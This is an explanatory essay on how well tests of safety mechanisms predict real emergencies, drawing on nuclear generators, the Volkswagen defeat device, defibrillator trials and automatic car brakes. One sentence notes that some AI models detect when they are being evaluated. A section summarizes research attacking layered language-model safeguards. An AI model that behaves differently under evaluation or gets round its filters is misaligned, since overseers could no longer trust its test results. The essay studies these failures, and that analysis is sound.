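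The operator therefore has to make r smaller. A second person who checks the valve's position and catches nine errors out of ten reduces r from 0.01 to 0.001. This takes extra time after every test, and the benefit is smaller if the second person trusts the first one's signature or works from the same faulty checklist. Where practical, staff can send water through the line after restoring it to confirm that the path is open. Under NRC guidance, inspectors should also look for systems that staff failed to realign after a test.

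### The best interval between tests

Even when staff restore everything correctly, the mechanism may be unable to respond during the test itself. If each test takes it out of service for d hours, testing adds d/τ to its unavailability, the fraction of time it is out of action. Hidden failures contribute λτ/2, so the total is

U = λτ/2 + d/τ

Longer intervals increase the first term and reduce the second. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to τ to zero:

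λ/2 − d/τ² = 0, so τ = √(2d/λ)

For the pipeline valve, with λ = 0.000002 per hour and d = 4 hours, the best interval is √4,000,000 = 2,000 hours, or nearly 12 weeks. Each term is then 0.002, so the unavailability is 0.004.

| Test interval | Hidden failures | Time spent testing | Total unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0002 | 0.0238 | 0.0240 |
| 1 month | 0.0007 | 0.0055 | 0.0062 |
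| 2,000 hours | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |
| 6 months | 0.0044 | 0.0009 | 0.0053 |
| 1 year | 0.0088 | 0.0005 | 0.0092 |

Weekly tests would make this valve more than twice as likely to be out of action as yearly tests would. Near the best interval, though, the exact choice matters little. Halving or doubling the best interval raises the unavailability by only a quarter, to 0.005. An engineer who underestimates the failure rate by a factor of four would test half as often as is ideal, which causes the same increase.

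The value of d depends on how and when staff test the valve. It is zero if the valve can still respond to a real demand during the test, or if the plant is shut down and does not need the valve. If staff follow every as-found test with maintenance and a second test, d might double to eight hours. The best interval would then be about 2,800 hours and the lowest unavailability about 0.0057. An operator may accept this higher unavailability to get reliable failure records, especially since staff know when a test is under way and can take precautions.

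A safety mechanism also can't respond to an emergency while it is out of service for maintenance, however reliably it works at other times. *Emergency diesel generator* (1994), a report from Brookhaven National Laboratory, found that nuclear plants' generators had become more reliable but were spending more time out of service for maintenance, much of it routinely scheduled.

The formula also leaves out wear. Suppose, as an invented example, that each test permanently raises the valve's failure rate by 0.1 percent of its original value. Over 20 years, weekly tests would roughly double the rate, while tests every 2,000 hours would raise it by about 9 percent. Such wear makes the best interval between tests longer, but few operators have the data to say by how much. The nuclear industry has an interest in the answer, and its American trade body, NEI, argues in *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility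 in Maintenance Checks* that limiting plants' freedom to change their test schedules would have increased both equipment wear and paperwork.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

A machine can also behave differently when it detects a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that did this in nearly half a million diesel cars. Although emissions controls are not emergency mechanisms, regulators had similarly relied on a laboratory pass to predict how they would work on the road.

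In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds while the steering wheel stays still. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the nitrogen oxide controls fully during the test but made them less effective on the road.

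In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from cars driven on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit when tested on rollers. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone did not explain the excess. The EPA later said that Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

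Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions for its cars' high emissions on the road. This was plausible because hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can all raise emissions. One way to check is to change something in the laboratory test that shouldn't affect emissions, such as turning the steering wheel. If emissions then rise sharply, the car's software was probably detecting the test and lowering emissions during it. Some AI models can also detect when they are being evaluated, which creates a similar problem for their developers.

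Repeating the standard test could not have revealed the fraud, because the software would have detected the test every time. The European Union introduced road tests for new models in September 2017. Road tests are harder for software to detect but less repeatable, because traffic, weather and drivers vary. Partly to allow for this, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

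### Unannounced tests

Staff who know the date of a test may prepare for it by charging the batteries, warming the engine or putting the best technician on duty. An unannounced test is the natural remedy when they do not record this preconditioning, because it checks the equipment and the staff in a more ordinary state.

Surprise tests leave faults hidden for longer on average, because the intervals between tests are uneven. A fault is more likely to arise in a long interval than in a short one, and it then stays hidden for longer. If tests come at random with the same average interval τ, the contribution of hidden failures to the average PFD doubles from λτ/2 to λτ. For the pipeline valve, random tests averaging one a year would raise the average PFD from 0.0088 to 0.0175.

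A manager can avoid most of this by choosing one random day in each calendar year. The average PFD then rises by only a sixth, to 0.0102, but that is just enough to take this valve out of level 2. After each year's test, staff would also know that there wouldn't be another before January. An occasional extra test would remove that certainty.

A completely unannounced test may be dangerous, because a control room crew that does not expect a valve to close may respond as if to a real emergency or shut down the plant. The crew on duty therefore usually needs to know about the test beforehand, which gives them a short time to prepare. The manager can limit this preparation by telling them only minutes before the test and forbidding any work on the equipment until someone has recorded the as-found result.

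## Redundant units that pass separately and fail together

Engineers often install two of the same safety mechanism, such as a valve, because one that passes its tests may still fail in an emergency. If each valve fails in one demand out of 100, both fail in one out of 10,000 when their failures are unrelated, but in one out of 100 when they always fail together. Testing each valve separately can't show which case applies, because each valve's failure rate is the same in both.

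Testing both units at once could show whether they tend to fail together, but supporting a claim that the pair fails at most once in 1,000 demands would take 2,995 such tests without a double failure. Engineers therefore estimate the risk of shared failures from the records of many plants.

### The beta-factor model

The usual model divides a unit's rate of hidden failures, λ, into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that disable both units, and the rest arises in each unit separately. If one working unit is enough, and staff test both on the same day, the pair's average PFD is

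PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

The first term is the chance that both valves fail separately. At t hours after a test, that chance is about ((1 − β)λt)², and the average of t² over the interval is τ²/3. Multiplying the two valves' average PFDs would give τ²/4 instead of τ²/3, which is too low because both valves are most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the next test. The second term is the single-valve formula applied to shared failures.

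For two of the pipeline valves, tested yearly and failing independently, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.0001. If 10 percent of failures affect both valves, the PFD is about 0.00096, more than nine times as high.

| β | Separate failures | Shared failures | PFD of the pair | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 0 | 0.00010 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.00010 | 0.00009 | 0.00019 | 3 |
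| 5% | 0.00009 | 0.00044 | 0.00053 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.00008 | 0.00088 | 0.00096 | 3 |
| 12% | 0.00008 | 0.00105 | 0.00113 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.00007 | 0.00175 | 0.00182 | 2 |

With β at 10 percent, adding a third valve lowers the PFD in this model only from 0.00096 to 0.00088, because every shared failure in the model disables all three valves. In practice, some shared failures would disable only two, so the real gain should be larger.

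Ma (2025), in *System Study*, estimates how often emergency power fails to start at American nuclear plants. The average probability of failure is 0.00092 at plants where one of two sources has to work, 0.00039 where one of three does, and 0.00026 with four or more. If the sources failed independently, adding a third would cut the risk about thirtyfold, rather than by a little more than half. These figures come from risk models that already allow for shared failures, so they illustrate the effect but do not independently confirm it.

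### Estimating β

Rahimi and Rausand (2013) explain in *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures of safety-instrumented system* that designers set β for a new plant by answering a list of questions, because the plant has no failure records. Once plants are running, analysts can count shared failures.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. Among 1,120 shutdown valves they found 279 hidden failures, 68 of which belonged to events in which valves failed from a shared cause. They also estimated β, the fraction of one unit's failures that also disable its partner in a redundant pair. They suggest a β of 12 percent for these valves, compared with 5 percent in a 2013 industry handbook. The 12 percent is about half the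 raw share of 68 in 279 because β is defined more narrowly.

Across seven groups of equipment, the new values of β range from 11 to 20 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent in the handbook. For the pair of pipeline valves, raising β from 5 to 12 percent doubles the PFD and moves the pair from level 3 to level 2, although neither valve's test record has changed.

The new values are uncertain too. Some installations had no shared failures in certain groups, while others had very many. Maintenance reports seldom give the underlying cause. Hauge and colleagues describe valves that stuck in a test. Staff cleaned and lubricated them, then recorded a successful second attempt. In another case, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a real fire. They shared a hydraulic unit that staff had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. An analyst could count this as a shared failure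 of the valves or as one failure of the hydraulic unit, and the choice changes β.

The nuclear industry has collected such data for longer but has still recorded few events. Only five American reactors have two or more turbine-driven pumps for auxiliary feedwater. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists no shared failures of these pumps between 2006 and 2020, and at most one ordinary failure of each type. The published estimates for these pumps therefore come almost entirely from the prior, which analysts built from data on other equipment.

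### Simultaneous and staggered tests

Staff can test both units in one session or stagger the tests, with valve A tested in January and valve B in July, for example. If one cause has disabled both valves, the next test of either will reveal the failure. When each valve is tested yearly, such a failure goes undetected for three months on average if the tests are staggered, and six if they are done together. For the pipeline valves with β at 10 percent, staggering roughly halves the pair's PFD, from 0.00096 to 0.00049.

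When one unit fails its test, staff should check the other immediately. Degonish (2026) notes in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* that American nuclear plants have to follow up on the other diesel generator within 24 hours. Without this check, staff might repair valve A and leave valve B broken for another six months.

Staggering can also prevent some shared failures. A technician who calibrates two sensors on the same morning with a faulty instrument may disable both. If another technician calibrates the second sensor six months later with a different instrument, the same error is less likely.

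Staggered tests cannot reveal faults that appear only when the units run together. Two generators might share a fuel line that can supply either one but not both, and each would pass alone. A test would reveal this fault only if both generators ran at the same time, and Degonish points out that tests in one session are not perfectly simultaneous in practice. Plants also stagger generator tests to keep some backup power available during each test.

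The estimated probability that both units in a pair fail together also depends on the test scheme. Testing both units at the same time gives staff one chance per round to find a shared failure, while staggering the tests gives them two. The same number of shared failures in the same number of rounds therefore implies about half the probability if the tests were staggered. Failure databases generally do not record which scheme a plant used.

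Degonish estimates what share of failures to start affect both diesel generators in a pair. The American data contain one shared failure and about 145 separate ones. The estimated share is 0.68 percent if the generators were tested simultaneously and 0.34 percent if the tests were staggered. Combining the data with a prior based on other equipment narrows the gap, with estimates of 0.87 and 0.57 percent.

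Even at these small percentages, shared failures account for most of the risk that two generators both fail. If each generator fails to start in 0.22 percent of demands, the figure Degonish uses, and the failures are independent, both would fail about once in 200,000 demands. Shared failures add a risk of about one in 52,000 or one in 79,000, depending on the assumed testing scheme. Degonish recommends the staggered estimate for diesel generators, because the rules make clear how plants test them, and the more cautious estimate where the testing scheme is unknown.

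### Shared faults that routine tests missed

Neither scheme helps if the test cannot detect the fault. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Provision Against Common-cause Failures by Improving Testing* (2022) examines 59 events at nuclear plants in which inadequate testing let shared faults arise or go unnoticed. In eight of them, every unit in the group had failed completely, and four of those involved emergency diesel generators.

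At one plant, wrong valve settings prevented both pumps in a pair from delivering their full flow. The fault lasted 14 years, until staff ran a full-scope test. At another, staff left cleaning filters in the intakes of three emergency feedwater pumps. The pumps passed their tests with clean water, but the filters would have clogged if an emergency had forced the plant to use raw water. At a third, three level sensors were connected to the wrong power supply and would have stopped working in an emergency.

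The agency concludes that none of the 59 events resulted from testing too seldom, although it also lists a sticking pilot valve that needed testing more than once a year. More frequent tests of the same kind would have helped little at most of these plants. The agency selected the events because testing had been inadequate, so they do not show how common such faults are.

A shared environment was the link between the units in only two of the 59 events. Records like these provide little evidence about floods, which are rare but can disable every unit at once.

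### Two floods

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The available emergency diesel generators started and supplied the plant for about 50 minutes. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site, where the ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level. Seawater flooded the basements that held most of these units' generators and much of their switchgear, the equipment that connects generators to the machines they power. Two air-cooled generators in a separate building largely escaped the water but could not deliver power because their switchgear was flooded. Units 1 to 4 lost all alternating current, and the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

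A routine generator test starts the engine and runs it under load in a dry building. The earthquake was a more realistic test because all the available generators had to supply power at once, and they did. But their success was no evidence of how they would perform in a flood. For a flood that covers the generators or their switchgear, β is close to 100 percent, whatever its value for ordinary failures.

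Analysis had already revealed the weakness. Japan's parliamentary commission on the accident reported in 2012 that regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching ground level could cut off all power.

Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York on 29 October 2012. According to the city's review, three hospitals (NYU Langone, Bellevue and Coney Island) had to evacuate during or after the storm because electrical and mechanical systems failed, including emergency power. Bellevue's main backup generators were on the 13th floor, but their fuel pumps were in the basement. When the basement flooded, staff and National Guard soldiers carried fuel up the stairs.

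American standards require hospitals to run their emergency generators under load for 30 minutes every month and for four hours every three years. A half-hour run may use only the fuel in the small tank near the engine. A four-hour run is more likely to need the fuel pumps, but it is done while the basement is dry. Each of Bellevue's generators could therefore pass both tests without showing that the pumps would work in a flood. Another generator on the 13th floor would have depended on the same pumps.

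### Separation, diversity and tests of the whole system

Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several units to that cause. The root cause might be sand in a pipe, and the coupling factor might be that two similar valves share that pipe. Engineers can prevent the shared failure by removing either one. A filter could keep out the sand. Separating the units or using different designs weakens the coupling.

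Separation means putting the units, and everything they depend on, in different places. One generator at Fukushima Daiichi kept working through the flood. It stood on higher ground than Units 1 to 4 and was cooled by air, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami had wrecked. It served Unit 6 and later supplied Unit 5 too. Two other air-cooled generators stayed dry but lost their switchgear, which shows that separating the engines alone is not enough.

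Diversity means using units of different designs or from different manufacturers. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes a plant where two of four heat exchangers failed because of poor manufacture, while the other two, from another manufacturer, survived. Diversity also requires more spare parts, procedures and training, each of which creates new opportunities for error.

Testing the whole system under one simulated event can reveal shared weaknesses that separate tests miss. In a hospital, staff could disconnect the whole building from outside power and run all the generators together until their tanks needed refilling. To simulate a flood, they could choose a water level and switch off everything below it. At Bellevue, that flood test would have stopped the fuel pumps, and the generators would have run out of fuel within hours. Where such a test would endanger patients, engineers can instead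 list every pump, cable and switch below the chosen level.

The result of an exercise depends on how severe a hazard its planners choose. Fukushima Daiichi's defences were designed for a tsunami of about six metres, and the generators would have appeared safe in an exercise that used that height.

### Stacked learned filters

AI developers also combine several safety filters so that one may catch what another misses, which identical copies would not do. Wyman and Johnson observe in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that shared hardware failures are often spread out in time, whereas identical software in redundant systems can fail simultaneously.

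Even different filters may fail together. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards around a small open language model, first separately and then in combination. Attacks tended to succeed on the same harmful requests whichever safeguard was used. But the results of two runs of one attack on the unprotected model matched about as closely, so Alotaibi and Ahmed do not attribute the overlap to the safeguards. Much of the overlap arose because the model answered some harmful requests more readily than others. Most of the safeguards shared no training data, so different training data may not be enough to make filters fail on different requests. Without the strongest safeguard, 57 percent of attacks succeeded against the remaining safeguards together, compared with the 47 percent predicted from separate measurements.

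Language models used for other tasks also make mistakes similar to one another's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that their errors become more alike as the models become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

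A filter stack is usually stricter than a majority vote because any one filter can block a message, but it still doesn't protect against errors that all the filters share. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested panels of three models on medical questions and found that many of the panels' high-risk errors were unanimous. The stricter rule also blocks more harmless messages. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack refused 83 percent of harmless requests, compared with the 60 percent predicted from separate measurements.

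## Where test results have been compared with real emergencies

The direct way to find out how often passed tests mislead is to compare test results with what happened in real emergencies. This is difficult for most safety mechanisms because emergencies are rare and the people handling them have little time to keep records. Researchers have still done it for standby equipment at American nuclear plants, for implanted heart defibrillators and, less directly, for automatic brakes in cars.

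### Generators and pumps at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants report the starts and failures of their emergency diesel generators to an industry database. More than 95 percent of the recorded demands are tests, so the failure rates engineers take from it are based almost entirely on tests. In *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, an Idaho National Laboratory report for the NRC, Ma (2023) checked whether those rates also hold when a plant really loses power.

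Ma searched the records from 2003 to 2022 for times when a switchboard backed up by a generator lost voltage. The generator then had to start, take over the load and keep running until normal power returned. Ma left out unplanned starts in which the switchboard still had power, because the generator did only part of its job.

Ma's other *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (2023) makes the same comparison for turbine-driven pumps. Steam from the plant drives these pumps, so they can supply cooling water even when there is no electricity for a motor.

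| Equipment and stage | Real demands or hours | Failures | Failures expected from industry rates | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator: starting | 597 | 0 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Generator: loading and first hour | 347 | 1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Generator: later running | 5,346 hours | 4 | 6.3 | Yes |
| Pump: starting | 837 | 4 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Pump: first hour | 452 | 7 | 1.2 | No |
| Pump: later running | 1,286 hours | 1 | 8.2 | Yes |

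The last column comes from a simulation. Each industry rate is a range of plausible values. For a generator's failure to start, the range runs from about 0.15 to 0.30 percent, with an average of 0.22 percent. 1,000 times, Ma drew a value from the range, used it to simulate the 597 real starts, and counted the failures. Ma considered the real record consistent with the industry rate if between 5 and 95 percent of the simulations had at least as many failures as the plants did. This rule does not work when the plants had no failures, because then the share is always 100 percent. For generator starts, which had no failures, Ma noted instead that such a record would occur about a quarter of the time.

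The generators' perfect starting record is weaker evidence than it looks. No failures in 597 starts limits the failure probability only to about 0.5 percent, more than twice the industry average of 0.22 percent. If generators failed to start twice as often in emergencies as the industry rate predicts, Ma's check would need four or five failures to detect the difference, and the chance of seeing that many in 597 starts would be little more than a quarter at best. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in real starts is no worse than 0.22 percent would take about 1,350 such starts without a failure, or 45 years at the recent pace. The starts are also not fully independent, because one storm can require every generator at a plant to start.

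The running hours are more informative. There were four failures in 5,346 hours, so with 95 percent confidence the failure rate is at most about 1.7 per thousand hours. The industry average is 1.2 per thousand hours, so generators are unlikely to run much worse in emergencies than expected from the tests.

The industry rates include real demands as well as tests, so the two sets of data being compared overlap. The overlap hardly affects the comparison for generators, because the 597 real starts were less than 1 percent of the roughly 82,000 starts in those years, and none of the 222 recorded failures to start occurred during a real demand.

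A more serious limit is that Ma doesn't count the sequencer, which connects the electrical loads one after another, or the generator room's ventilation as part of the generator. Either could fail and leave a plant without usable power, and the comparison would still record a success. An average for the whole industry can also be wrong for a particular plant. Across all demands, four generators from one manufacturer failed 38 times, compared with 12 predicted from industry rates, and three from another failed 25 times, compared with nine predicted.

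In real emergencies, the pumps started about as reliably as expected, but seven of them failed in the first hour, nearly six times the expected number. Ma concludes that they perform worse on a real demand than in a test. The plants' yearly counts from 2003 to 2022 are consistent with this. Real emergencies made up 1.5 percent of the roughly 29,800 demands of all kinds, but 13 percent of the 54 first-hour failures.

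The strength of this evidence depends on how much the pumps' chance of failing varies between plants. If every pump had the same chance of failing, seven or more failures would occur by luck only about once in 5,000 times. If each plant's pumps instead have their own failure probability, drawn from a wide range, as Ma allows, the chance rises to 4 percent, barely below the 5 percent limit. With six comparisons in the table, there would be up to a one in four chance that at least one fell below the limit by luck.

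The wide range also explains why, in the last row, one failure counts as consistent with an expected 8.2. The highest plausible failure rate for later running is about 2,000 times the lowest, so almost any small number of failures would have counted as consistent.

The counts do not show why the pumps failed in their first hour. Across all the records, most pump failures involve the turbine, especially the governor that controls its speed. A governor may have to make more adjustments in an emergency, when steam pressure and the need for water keep changing, than in a steady test. If so, the pumps would be another case of test conditions being too easy, but confirming this would require examining the seven failures.

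### Long runs and generators under repair

For *Emergency Diesel Generator Power System Reliability 1987–1993* (1996), Grant, Poloski and colleagues wanted data typical of a generator's actual response to a loss of voltage. They therefore based their main estimate on 181 unplanned demands and 682 of the long tests that plants ran every 18 months, and left out the monthly tests. Among these demands and long tests, they found 50 failures.

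The long tests revealed faults that the monthly tests could miss. When a generator started but later stopped, the usual cause was a leaking or loose part, often one assembled badly during maintenance. Many of these faults appeared only after the engine had run for more than an hour, which was longer than the monthly test.

The unplanned demands exposed different faults again. Several generators failed because temperature and pressure switches in their automatic shutdown circuits acted intermittently. In about half of these cases, staff found no cause and restarted the generator without repairing anything. One search for a cause lasted two and a half hours, and the switchboard had no power throughout. When generators failed to start in the long tests, the cause was more often a blown fuse or faulty relay. Tests and emergencies can therefore produce similar failure rates even though different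 faults are responsible. An operator who repairs only the faults found in tests may leave in place those that cause failures in emergencies.

Grant and colleagues estimated that a generator would fail to do its job in 4.4 percent of eight-hour emergencies, after allowing for failures that staff could fix in time. About 70 percent of that figure came from generators that were out for maintenance when they were needed. Staff do not test a generator while it is out of service, so test records cover only generators that are ready to run. The NRC's rule on total power loss had assumed that a generator would be under maintenance a negligible 0.7 percent of the time, but Grant and colleagues found about 3 percent.

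Ma gives a more recent average of 1.5 percent for time lost to testing and maintenance. This is still about seven times the probability that an available generator fails to start. Shortening overhauls would help the plant's operators much more than further improving the starting record.

Records of long runs can also correct estimates that are too pessimistic. For an eight-hour emergency, the plants' own risk assessments agreed fairly well with the data Grant and colleagues collected. For a 24-hour emergency, the assessments put the probability that a generator would stop running about 30 times too high on average.

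When a generator fails in a real emergency, operators need to know how soon staff can repair it. Ma could find no repair times from real emergencies, and instead used repair times from ordinary unplanned outages, half of which were longer than about 15 hours. Staff might work faster in an emergency, or they might be slowed by a lack of light, spare parts and people.

### Defibrillators with and without a test shock

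An implantable defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and delivers an electric shock if it detects a rhythm that could soon be fatal. A transvenous device has a lead that runs through a vein into the heart. The newer subcutaneous device lies under the skin outside the rib cage, with its lead beside the breastbone.

Doctors have traditionally tested each implantable defibrillator during the operation to implant it. They set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and watch whether the device ends it. According to *Defibrillation testing during implantation of the subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, doctors at first gave weaker and weaker shocks to find the weakest that worked, and repeated the test periodically. They now usually give a single shock at implantation.

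Medical researchers can randomly assign patients to have the test or go without it and then wait for real emergencies, which would be impractical at a power plant. Two such trials, SIMPLE and NORDIC ICD, studied transvenous defibrillators. *PRAETORIAN DFT Trial*, a summary sheet from the device manufacturer Boston Scientific, reports that omitting the test was non-inferior in both, meaning that the results ruled out any disadvantage larger than a small margin agreed in advance. The test did not make later shocks more effective or affect mortality. The Dutch trial register Onderzoek met mensen also records that routine testing in SIMPLE did not reduce deaths from abnormal heart rhythms.

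After the SIMPLE trial, defibrillation testing was no longer mandatory for transvenous devices, according to *State‐of‐the‐art consensus on non‐transvenous implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator therapy*. The manufacturer still recommended it for subcutaneous devices because nobody had done a randomised trial with them.

Knops, Marquie and colleagues report the PRAETORIAN-DFT trial in *Subcutaneous Defibrillator Implantation With or Without Defibrillation Test*. They assigned 965 patients at 37 hospitals to implantation with or without a defibrillation test and followed them for a median of 41 months. The main outcome was a failed first shock when a dangerous rhythm arose on its own.

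| Outcome | Without test shock (483 patients) | With test shock (482 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed first shock in a real episode | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Death from any cause | 35 | 39 |
| Death from an abnormal heart rhythm | 1 | 3 |
| Complication possibly due to the test | 0 | 1.7% |
| Any listed complication within 30 days | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The patients who skipped the test had fewer complications, and their rate of failed first shocks was 0.6 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.6 points lower to 1.4 points higher. Knops and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept any increase of less than 3 points. That limit was generous, since a failure rate of 2.3 percent could have more than doubled and stayed within it. The confidence interval gives a tighter limit, but it still allows for an increase of more than half.

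Before patients in the group without a test left hospital, doctors used chest X-rays to calculate a score that reflects the device's position and the fat around it, both of which affect how much of the current reaches the heart. A score of 90 or more was a reason to do the test after all, but 95 percent of the group scored lower. The trial therefore supports replacing the test shock with an X-ray check, but provides no evidence about implanting a device without any check.

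Even if the test worked perfectly, it would be unlikely to help much, because few patients would fail it. Boston Scientific reports that the test succeeded 99 percent of the time in patients with scores below 90. If that held for all 482 patients who had the test, about five would have failed it, and doctors could have moved their devices. If a fifth of those five later needed a shock, the test would have prevented one failed first shock. Only about eight patients in one group and 11 in the other had a failed first shock, so a trial of this size could not detect such a small benefit.

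A successful test might not predict a successful rescue. *Intraoperative Application of the PRAETORIAN Score to Predict Optimal Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator* notes that the fibrillation doctors set off during the test is artificial and brief, and may not resemble the more complicated rhythms that arise on their own. A real emergency may also come years later, after a lead has moved or the heart disease has worsened.

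The finding that the test adds little does not show how reliable defibrillators are. The figures of 1.7 and 2.3 percent are shares of all patients, including those who never needed a shock, so they are much lower than the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Healio's *Shock efficacy comparable between subcutaneous, transvenous ICDs* (2021) describes an earlier trial with 849 patients that comes closer to measuring the PFD. Shocks were effective 93.8 percent of the time with subcutaneous devices and 91.6 percent with transvenous ones. Treated as a PFD, the failure rate of 6 to 8 percent falls within integrity level 1. The patient's chances are better than this, because a defibrillator can usually give another shock if the first one fails.

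Boston Scientific, which makes the subcutaneous device, paid for PRAETORIAN-DFT and would benefit from a simpler operation, which is a reason for others to repeat the trial. However, random assignment and a main outcome fixed in advance leave less room for bias than a review of past cases. The company is now reconsidering its recommendation to test.

### Automatic brakes in cars

An automatic emergency brake uses cameras, and often radar, to detect an obstacle ahead, and stops the car if the driver does not. The software that recognises pedestrians is usually a neural network trained on images, so it is more like a learned safety filter than a generator or a defibrillator is. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, rates these systems on a test track and studies crash records.

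Crash records cannot directly give the probability that an automatic emergency brake will fail when needed, because nobody records most of the occasions when it works. Researchers instead compare how often cars with and without the system crash. By this measure, the brakes prevent as many as half of all front-to-rear crashes, according to IIHS.

Even so, when IIHS introduced a tougher track test in 2024, only one of the first ten small sport utility vehicles earned a good rating. Two were rated acceptable, three marginal and four poor. The poor ratings did not contradict the crash records, because IIHS had designed the test around the dangerous, higher-speed crashes that the brakes were still failing to prevent, which made it harder than the average emergency.

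Manufacturers improved quickly. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating. The institute's president said vehicles that excel in the test will save lives. He may well be right, but manufacturers knew what the test contained and could design for it. Researchers will need later crash records to measure how much of the improvement carries over to the road.

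In crash records, pedestrian crash prevention systems reduced pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a third of all pedestrian crashes but three quarters of the fatal ones happen on dark roads. If the brakes do nothing there, an overall reduction of 27 percent means that they prevent about 40 percent of crashes elsewhere. If they also work equally well in mild and severe crashes, they would prevent only about 10 percent of fatal crashes, so the 27 percent figure would be nearly three times too high for deaths.

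IIHS added a night test, and few cars did well in it at first. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* lists only four 2022 models with the top rating of "superior". Darkness was only one difference between the track and the road. The institute's standard dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and in January 2025 IIHS published a study of the effects of changing their clothing.

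The researchers tested three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. An adult-sized dummy crossed the track at a right angle while the car approached at 25 miles (40 km) an hour. The dummy wore either black or reflective clothes, and the researchers used three levels of street lighting, including none. *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025) reports that the CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of the runs and the CX-5 in 88 percent. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore clothing with reflective markings. The Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

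Carrier Management (2025) reports that the Forester had earned "superior" in the earlier night test and the CR-V "advanced", the next rating down. The ratings put the two cars in the right order but gave little indication that the CR-V would miss most of the dummies in the clothing study, where conditions were slightly different. Reflective clothing makes a pedestrian easier for a human driver to see, so an engineer could easily have assumed that this difference from the test was harmless or even helpful.

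The clothing study shows that one pass in the dark covers only a small part of the range of night conditions. But the study is itself a track test of three models, so it does not show how often cars hit people in reflective clothing on real roads. It also cannot explain the crash records on its own, since most pedestrians at night do not wear such clothing.

### When tests predicted well

Test results most accurately predicted how diesel generators would start and run. In a monthly test, the engine does nearly the same work at a similar load as it does in a power cut, and that work varies little from one power cut to another. Predictions were worse when an emergency differed from the test in a specific way, such as lasting longer than the test run or beginning while a generator was under repair. An engineer could have identified both differences in advance from the test procedure and the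 maintenance schedule.

Pedestrians vary far more than power cuts do, in clothing, lighting, posture and direction. Engineers can calculate a valve's thrust with a formula, but they have no formula to predict how a neural network that has recognised a pedestrian in a dark jacket will respond to one in a reflective jacket.

The defibrillator test has a different weakness. Nearly every well-placed device passes, so even if the test is realistic, a pass changes very little in the doctor's estimate of whether the device will work in an emergency. A test helps in choosing between units only if a fair number of the bad ones fail it.

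Test results in these fields may also match performance in emergencies more closely than average. Over decades, the NRC has revised its rules for testing generators at nuclear plants, partly in response to real failures, and plants must report the results. Ma's figures are therefore poor evidence about an office basement generator whose weekly test is ten minutes of idling. The comparison also covers ordinary power failures, and the next flood or earthquake may be very different.

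### Using real demands as tests

Every real demand on a safety mechanism provides some information about its condition, but plants often don't use it. *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) examines when a plant can count a demand as a test. They wrote the paper because manufacturers and oil companies wanted to avoid stopping production to test equipment that had recently operated.

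Jin and colleagues distinguish critical demands, in which a failure could lead to an accident, from non-critical ones. For example, a drilling crew uses one type of ram in a blowout preventer to hold up the drill pipe during normal work. The same ram has to close around the pipe and stop the flow if the well gets out of control. If the ram jams during normal work, the crew can repair it before an emergency. Jin and colleagues don't count critical demands as tests, because a hidden failure revealed by one has already done its harm.

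A non-critical demand resembles a test only if staff inspect the equipment afterwards. If a plant has three gas detectors and raises the alarm when any two detect gas, a successful alarm does not show whether the third was working. Without an inspection, a broken detector could go unnoticed through many successful alarms, until a second one failed and the system could no longer respond.

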